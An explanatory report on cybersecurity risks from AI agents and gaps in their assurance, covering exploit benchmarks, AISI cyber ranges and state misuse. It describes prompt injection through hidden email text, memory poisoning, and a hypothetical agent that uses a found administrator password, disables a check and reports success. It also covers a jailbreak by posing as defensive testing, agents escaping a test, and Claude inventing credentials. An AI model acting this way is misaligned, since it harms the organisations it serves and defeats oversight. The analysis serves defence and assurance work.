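# Cybersecurity risks posed by autonomous AI systems and gaps in their assurance

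## What AI agents, cyberattacks and assurance are

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools and a memory that let it plan and act over many steps towards a goal. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent can search a mailbox, run commands, change files and send messages, sometimes for hours without anyone approving each step. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving its steps.

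AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their spread raises two questions for cybersecurity, the protection of computers and data from unauthorised access and damage. The first is how agents come to cause harm, and the second is whether anyone has good grounds for trusting a particular agent.

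### How an agent works

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as one or more generative AI models combined with "scaffolding software". Scaffolding is the surrounding program through which a model can use tools. The model itself only produces text, and the scaffolding turns some of that text into actions.

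An accounting firm might use one such agent. The agent can read the firm's shared mailbox, edit the code of its client website and use a company credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its holder may access a system. An employee asks the agent to fix a problem that stops clients from downloading invoices longer than ten pages.

The agent then works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the office agent would work in much the same way. The scaffolding first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the employee's request. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is an action through software such as running a command, opening a page or sending an email. Here the model might write a short plan and then call a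 tool to search the mailbox. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the end of the prompt. The model processes the longer prompt and calls a tool to open the file that builds the invoices. It changes a size limit, runs a test, gets an error and changes something else. When the model produces a final reply instead of another tool call, the loop ends and the employee reads that the download works. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

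Prompts have a maximum length, so Codex replaces the conversation history with a shorter version when it grows too long. Many agents also have storage that outlasts the task. The office agent might save a note that the test server needs a restart after every edit, and retrieve it a month later.

Emails from strangers enter the same prompt as the employee's request. Codex ranks the messages in its prompt by source to indicate how much weight the model should give each one, but a low-ranking message can still influence what comes next. Codex also has a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. Bolin explains that this sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so an agent described as sandboxed may still take some actions outside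 the sandbox.

### Levels of autonomy

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy and rates the security risk of each.

| Level | What the system does | What the level adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0, static inference | Gives one response to one request | Minimal risk, since fixed inputs give fixed outputs |
| 1, assistive | Follows explicit instructions in a single step | Low risk, since behaviour stays narrow |
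| 2, tool-assisted | Uses tools over several steps, with preset logic | Moderate risk: the path now depends on the data the system meets |
| 3, adaptive or semi-agentic | Plans, acts and reflects with little oversight | High risk: the system partly directs itself |
| 4, fully agentic | Plans, acts and learns continuously on open-ended problems | Very high risk: people find the behaviour hard to audit |

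At level 1, bad advice takes effect only if a person acts on it. At level 2, a misleading document can change which tool the system runs next. At level 3, the system also takes steps that nobody specified in advance. At level 4, the system keeps changing, so last month's audit may no longer describe its behaviour accurately.

These ratings are judgements, not measured accident rates. Other scales divide the range differently, so "level 4" means little without the name of the scale. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses levels 1 to 5. Its level 4 is an agent that revises its own strategies after failures, and its level 5 is a lifelong assistant, which does not yet exist.

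An agent's autonomy depends on how it is deployed as well as on the model. The office agent is at level 3 in Lazer and colleagues' scheme, but the same model would be closer to level 2 if the firm fixed the sequence of steps in advance and required an employee to approve every edit.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most terms used to describe cyberattacks predate AI agents. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts attackers' techniques under 15 goals. In an ordinary break-in at the accounting firm, attackers without AI would pursue most of these goals.

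The intruders start by finding out what software the firm exposes to the internet and collecting the accounts and servers they will need. To get in, they might use a stolen credential or look for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. For a vulnerability, they also need an exploit, a working method of using that flaw to gain access or control. If the software's maker has published a fix, the firm can install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed.

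Once inside, the intruders run their own code and set up a way to come back. The first account they reach often belongs to an ordinary employee, so they try to gain higher privileges, such as an administrator's right to change settings for everyone. They steal more passwords, map the network and move to other machines until they find something worth having, perhaps the clients' tax records. Then they copy the data out, destroy it or lock the firm out of it. Meanwhile they hide their traces, disable security tools and keep a channel open to the machines they control. Real attackers skip some of these stages and return to earlier ones.

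An agent can let an attack begin further along this path. The office agent already has an account inside the firm, a credential and permission to change code, so anyone who gains control of it starts with that access.

### Three routes to harm

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an agent to cause harm. An accountant about to leave for a competitor could tell the office agent to copy the client list to a private address and delete the records of the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar insider, who asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Misuse also includes attacks by criminals outside the firm who run their own agent and need no access to the firm's.

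In a takeover, an outsider gains control of an agent that somebody else is using properly. For example, a stranger could send the shared mailbox a routine query about an invoice, with a line in white text telling the agent to forward its credential to an outside address. When the employee innocently asks the agent to search the mailbox, that line enters the prompt. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for planting text in what an agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. If the text instead gets the agent to store a false note that affects later tasks, the attack is called memory poisoning. Outsiders can also take over an agent through its tools. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad access, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs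 look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

An unintended attack has no human attacker. Suppose the office agent is still trying to fix the invoices and the test server rejects its login. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old email in the mailbox, uses it to enter the server and switches off the check that was blocking the test. Nobody asked the agent to do this, and the employee may see only a message that the task is complete. On the server, the event looks like credential theft followed by misuse of an administrator's account.

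NIST makes a similar division in its notice, which separates attacks on agents, and models with deliberately placed backdoors, from the risk that an uncompromised model threatens security through its own behaviour. The notice leaves the use of agents for cyberattacks to other guidance. Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. For example, a thief who logs in with an employee's stolen password and gives the agent orders is an outsider, but the agent receives those orders through the proper channel. The division is still useful because defences against one kind of risk often do little against another. Strict rules about who may instruct the office agent would not remove the white text from the email, and a perfect filter for such text would not stop the agent from using the administrator's password.

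### Assurance, controls and governance

NIST, adapting an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. For an AI agent, assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence that others can examine, that the system is acceptably safe and secure for a stated use. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

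For the office agent, the claim might be that nothing it reads in an email will cause this version of the model, with these tools and this credential, to send client data outside the firm. The evidence might be a set of trial runs with hostile emails. The argument, which is easy to leave out, would have to cover why those emails resemble the ones real attackers would write and why the version in the trials behaves like the version in the office.

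An assurance case is a written record of all this, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for a bounded claim that specifies the model version, the tools, the operating conditions, the criteria for acceptable risk and the changes that would require new checks. It also warns against adding up pieces of evidence that share a weakness. For example, a thousand test emails written by one person may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

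Security controls are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as a sandbox or a rule that blocks email to unknown addresses. Governance assigns permissions and responsibilities, such as who may connect a new tool to the agent, who reviews its logs and who answers for a leak. An untested control or a policy that nobody follows would give the accounting firm no assurance. Good assurance work can also show that the evidence does not support the claim.

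### Why methods for fixed software fit badly

Engineers usually test software on the assumption that it is deterministic, meaning that the same program, with the same input and in the same state, does the same thing. Dykstra (2026) writes in *Accountable partial understanding* that when software surprises its operators, they trace the path from input, state and code to output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

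This assumption fails for agents even when nobody is attacking them. The software usually selects a model's words partly at random, and the websites and files the agent uses change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines that randomness, ambiguous instructions, and differences in plans between attempts as sources of variation.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the variation by running each task repeatedly. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 because its results are predictable, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64 and has only about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Across 15 models and two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), they found that recent gains in capability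 had brought only small gains in reliability.

Later work also found that agents' results vary a lot between repeated runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, five times each under identical conditions, and graded each result as pass, partial or fail. They excluded runs that broke down for technical reasons, such as a sandbox failure. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46% of the tasks received different grades across repeated runs.

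Testing security is harder still. Suppose the accounting firm sends its agent 300 hostile emails and the agent ignores them all. If each email has the same independent chance of working, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent a thousand such emails could expect about ten to work. Real attackers also rewrite their emails until one gets through, rather than picking them at random from the firm's test set.

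Dykstra points out that an agent's behaviour may depend on prompts, retrieved documents, available tools, past interactions and the state of outside systems, as well as on code. The firm could test its agent on Monday and see different behaviour on Tuesday because one email arrived. Assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable product, a stable body of evidence and changes that people manage. Dykstra argues that agents make all three assumptions harder to rely on. A supplier may replace the model. AI tools may select or write the evidence, and a coding agent may even edit the tests that its own code has to pass. Changes may also come too fast for anyone to revise the assurance argument by hand.

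Testers often use a second language model to judge an agent's work, and the judge's verdicts can vary too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes evidence that such judges can reach different verdicts when someone merely reorders the material. The review recommends repeated runs, statistical confidence and independent evaluators rather than reliance on a single pass or fail. It treats getting reproducible evidence as an unsolved problem when both the agent and its judge vary.

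Firms trust people with mailboxes and passwords even though people are inconsistent too. Dykstra argues that people differ from agents because a colleague who signs something off is responsible for it, reviews run at a pace suited to human work, and people often say when they are unsure. Agents have little of this unless somebody builds it, and anyone who can influence what they read may be able to steer them.

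Older methods still work on much of what surrounds the model. Login checks, permission settings and sandboxes are ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to secure agents within their existing cybersecurity practice, giving each agent only the privileges its task requires. The accounting firm can use conventional testing to establish whether the agent's credential opens the payroll server, but it is much harder to test whether the agent will ever try to open it.

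## How good AI agents are at finding and exploiting software flaws

Writing exploits has been hard even for specialists, so many people who could read about a vulnerability couldn't exploit it. AI agents are removing that obstacle. In May 2026, the best agent in one large test wrote working exploits for about one in six known flaws. By November, a newer model did so for almost half, although probably under looser conditions.

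### How ExploitGym works

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built that test, *ExploitGym*, from 898 known vulnerabilities in real software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 from V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

Many of the flaws are errors in handling memory. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a file's title, and someone gives it a file with an 80-byte title. The extra 16 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and the program usually crashes. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may instead get the program to run the attacker's commands. The crash shows that a vulnerability exists, but most of the effort goes into turning that crash into a way to run commands, which is what ExploitGym tests.

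For each task the agent receives the program's source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It does not get the official fix, which would reveal the cause. The agent develops its exploit in one environment and sends it to a copy of the vulnerable program in a second environment, which it can reset without limit. The second environment holds a secret string, called a flag, that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have.

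To pass a task, an agent must submit the correct flag and an AI judge must accept its method. The judge checks the record of the run to decide whether the agent used the assigned flaw or got in some other way. Wang and colleagues tested two such judges against 58 runs that experts had labelled by hand. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. An agent's score is the share of the 898 tasks it passes.

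In the main experiment, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. The models differed most on the kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one.

In one run, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line program that tripped an internal check in a debugging build of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary build. It worked out that the flaw depended on the type of object it passed in, and built an object that made V8 read past the end of a piece of memory. It used the leaked contents to learn where other data was stored. It then forged an object that let it read any address, located a system library and redirected one of V8's own function calls to the program that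 prints the flag.

That run succeeded with V8's usual protections off, as they were throughout the main experiment. One of these protections loads programs at random places in memory, so an attacker cannot predict where anything is. When Wang and colleagues repeated the solved tasks with standard protections on, GPT-5.4 could no longer complete its V8 exploit. Mythos Preview went from 157 successes to 45, and GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21. Decades-old defences therefore still stop most of these exploits, but not all.

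In another respect, the score understates what the agents did. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but the judges rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's and 90 of GPT-5.5's because the agent had used a flaw other than the assigned one. Often the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Sometimes it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the code for another. Excluding these runs is reasonable for a benchmark, because old software can contain flaws that are already public and easy to exploit, but a real attacker would not care which flaw worked.

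### Newer models' scores

The ExploitGym paper describes models from the spring of 2026, and later ones do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released that September, reports a score of 42.4%, against 30.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 5 November OpenAI introduced a model for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. It solved 48.5% of the tasks, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

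| Model | ExploitGym score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | Wang and colleagues, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.0% | Wang and colleagues, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
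| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Radar Digital, November 2026 |

These scores do not all come from the same set-up. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without a time limit, though it says both are fast enough for this to matter little. Time did matter for Mythos Preview, which kept solving tasks well past two hours when Wang and colleagues let it run for six. OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, but Radar Digital reports only 32.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Either the successor was worse at this or the set-up changed. A gap of a few points between two reports is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. The 12-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is firmer evidence, since OpenAI tested both in the same way.

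A perfect score is probably impossible. Some flaws crash a program but give an attacker no way to run code, and Wang and colleagues can't identify all of these because they don't have a working exploit for every task. They privately estimated that 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable with protections off, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks and GPT-6 Cyber about 75%.

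Old vulnerabilities cause another problem, because a model may have read about them during training. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes ExploitBench, a test of V8 exploits built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 severe V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the new version, or 11.5% when OpenAI loosened a limit on the number of steps.

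Memorisation of old flaws may explain part of the drop from 100% to 39%, but probably not all of it. The original ExploitBench contains flaws that its makers knew or strongly suspected were exploitable, while some in the fresh set may not be exploitable. During the fresh test, GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited two zero-days, which it could not have memorised.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting one

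Attacking unfamiliar software requires both finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which Epoch AI treats as separate skills. Finding a vulnerability can involve reading a large program and noticing a line that mishandles memory. ExploitGym mostly measures exploit development. The distinction matters for Mythos Preview in particular, because Anthropic presented the model in April 2026 as a leap in both skills. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models.

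Epoch AI found that the leap in exploitation was real. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index and plotted the scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

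*CyberGym* (2025) tests agents on 1,507 known vulnerabilities. An agent passes if, given a description of a flaw, it can write an input that triggers it. ExploitGym took many of its tasks from CyberGym, but starts from the point where the flaw can already be triggered. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially exhausted as a measure of progress.

The ability to find flaws is harder to judge because Epoch AI found no public benchmark for it that left room for higher scores. Epoch AI used counts of published vulnerabilities instead. Among 21 large organisations, the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model did not find new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that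 models of this generation did a year's worth of its usual attack testing in under three weeks.

These counts rose alongside spending, so earlier models might have found the same flaws if companies had paid for as many searches. The start-up AISLE reported that even small, openly available models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is easier than searching a whole program for it, so this result doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaws on their own.

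The curl project provides better evidence because its data-transfer code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear whether the model is better at finding flaws, but that it does seem better at judging how serious they are and at avoiding false alarms. Skill at exploiting flaws helps in finding them, because an agent that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real before anyone spends time on it.

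Newer models have continued to find flaws. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its November model better at discovering them. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and to write 948 exploits that gain higher privileges in the Linux kernel. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Mythos Preview, so the earlier searches had not found all its flaws. The totals do not show how much people helped or how much the search cost.

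### Attacks on whole networks

Exploiting one machine is only part of an intrusion. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, uses cyber ranges to measure how well agents carry out whole intrusions. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that an agent must break into without help. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete.

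In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking challenge, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. It follows many recommended practices for defending a network, and its builders did not plant a way in, although they had done so in the earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

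AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, typically in 15.4 hours and for $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

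GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but every run used the same network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The result is strong evidence that the model can plan and complete a long intrusion into a well-built network when nobody interferes, but much weaker evidence about how it would fare against a company whose staff are looking for intruders.

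OpenAI and the security company Irregular give different accounts of how well GPT-6 Astra can attack hardened systems, whose operators have removed weak settings and added protections. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its risk framework. A model reaches this level if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In tests that OpenAI describes, GPT-6 Astra used previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. Irregular tested the same model and judged that it could endanger real systems, but wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

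The two companies may have used different targets, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning. AISI's results support OpenAI's rating. Until testers agree on the targets, "Critical" is best read to mean that the model can attack many well-protected systems, though perhaps not the best-protected ones.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some of the latest findings concern the mathematics of cryptography rather than faulty programs. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who they are dealing with. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping the methods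 secret.

They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings do not break a standard that online finance relies on, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

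A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm affects every system that uses it, and replacing the algorithm in all of them can take years, whereas a program's maker can usually fix a flaw with an update. Secrecy therefore makes more sense for cryptographic weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how urgently an algorithm needs replacing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within a few companies or one country.

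### From a test score to real damage

If someone aimed an agent of this class at the accounting firm, the first difference from a test is that people may be watching. In ExploitGym an agent can crash the target and reset it many times. At the firm, repeated crashes might lead an employee to call for help, and one call could end the attack. Agents have improved less at avoiding notice than at other tasks. In Irregular's single-skill tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This weakness helps only organisations that monitor their networks, and many small firms have nobody to do it at night.

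An attacker also knows less about a real target. ExploitGym provides source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, whereas the firm may run commercial software whose source code is secret. That secrecy now protects the firm less than it used to, because AI models have become better at working out what a program does from its compiled form alone. On SRE-Bench, which tests this skill, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

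Cost has become a weak barrier too. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 used about $23 of computing for each task it solved, or about $260 per exploit when failed attempts are included. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra cost even less per success. These figures leave out the attacker's other expenses, but they are small next to a skilled person's wages for the same work.

Access to the models remains a more serious obstacle. The capability tests used models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot get. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped every exploit attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent made any tool calls. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong safeguards, and Mythos as the one for organisations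 that apply to use it for approved security or biomedical work.

Safeguards of this kind can fail when someone tries to defeat them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prompts written to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's products also use monitoring systems as a further check.

Attackers can also avoid the leading AI companies. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has observed more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes their falling cost largely to hacking software that runs on cheap, capable open models or on access from illegal resellers. These attackers exploit old weaknesses, so a server without last year's updates is a more pressing danger to the accounting firm than a zero-day.

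### Whether defenders can keep up

Exploit writing is useful to both attackers and defenders, and in 2026 defenders used it on a very large scale. By mid-November, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and also credits language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

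Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so a higher count does not mean that software got worse. VulnCheck also found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. But if that share holds steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, to about 1,400. Some flaws recorded late in the year will not be exploited until 2027.

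*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced an increase in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true, because criminals may be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

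People who expect defenders to benefit more than attackers can point to some lasting advantages. A software maker can search its own code before release, with access to the source and no need to avoid detection. Many defenders can search at once, as Epoch AI notes. When one of them finds a flaw, a single fix protects everyone who installs it and makes attackers' searches for that flaw useless. The curl result suggests that repeated searches could leave few flaws to find, since a much stronger model found almost nothing after several AI tools had gone through the code. Restricted releases can give defenders a head start of some months, and standard protections stopped most of the exploits in Wang and colleagues' experiment. On this view, 2026 is a costly period in which the industry fixes decades of old flaws, leaving attackers fewer to exploit afterwards.

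The main counterargument is that flaws take time to fix after they are found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the listed flaws had a recorded fix. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger, and recent reports take time to work through. Still, many maintainers are volunteers, and an agent can send them reports much faster than they can test and release fixes.

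Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was while organisations that have not installed the fix remain exposed. Attackers then start from roughly the same point as agents in ExploitGym, with a known vulnerability but no exploit. If agents can write the exploit in an hour, a firm that installs updates once a month is in danger for most of the month. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos would force defenders to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

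Defenders are also less free than attackers to use agents. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that this imbalance will help attackers, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker loses little if an agent breaks a stranger's server. A hospital that lets an agent change settings on its live network risks shutting down equipment that patients need, so it will probably want a person to approve each change. Waiting for approval slows the agent to human speed, while the attacks it is defending against move faster.

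The evidence for 2026 fits both arguments because they largely concern different defenders. Microsoft, Mozilla and the Linux developers can search their own code and release many fixes. The accounting firm writes little software and mainly depends on other people's updates, so finding more flaws helps it only if someone installs the fixes. It doesn't help protect old devices whose makers no longer issue updates. Defenders of well-maintained software may well gain the advantage while everyone else becomes easier to attack, at least until updates become faster and more automatic.

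### Who gets the strongest models

Restricting a model's full abilities to vetted organisations can give them the same head start, letting them find and fix flaws before criminals get a similar tool. The companies have therefore loosened their controls in stages. At launch, GPT-6 Astra reviewed code and wrote fixes for ordinary customers but refused to write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers who had passed identity checks. Anthropic lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that its filters will keep blocking some harmless or borderline security work while the company improves them.

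Those blocks hinder defenders. The maintainer of a small open-source project can ask a general model to look for flaws but may not get the exploit needed to confirm that a flaw is real. Epoch AI saw that kind of checking as one of Mythos Preview's main practical benefits. The blocks matter more during an incident, because investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct what it did, and their requests can resemble an attacker's. After OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that the safety filters on commercial models had blocked its incident responders.

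Removing the filters for everyone would help attackers as well as such responders. Vetting works better for large companies that can apply in advance, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded their vetting programmes. It helps less when a firm discovers during an intrusion that it needs the stronger model, and the intruder may be using an open model that requires no application.

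## How criminals and states use AI agents in attacks

Criminals and state spies have used AI agents to break into real organisations since at least September 2025. In most known cases, a person chose the targets and agents did much of the break-in and data theft. By November 2026, investigators had found a system that could go from a newly published software fix to a break-in without anyone approving the steps in between.

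### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it attributed the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into some of them, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

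The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* that attackers got around Anthropic's safeguards by presenting the cyberattack to Claude as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each intrusion. Anthropic banned the accounts and added ways to detect similar attacks.

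There are good reasons to doubt the 80 to 90% estimate, which comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check, and depends on what one counts. An agent might make a thousand tool calls to map a network while a person makes five decisions, one of which is to attack a particular ministry. The agent would have done more than 99% of the work by number of actions, but the attack wouldn't have happened without the person. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, so some of its independent work achieved nothing and the attackers had to check its results. But they got into real organisations, so even a much lower figure would have been a large change from using a chatbot for advice.

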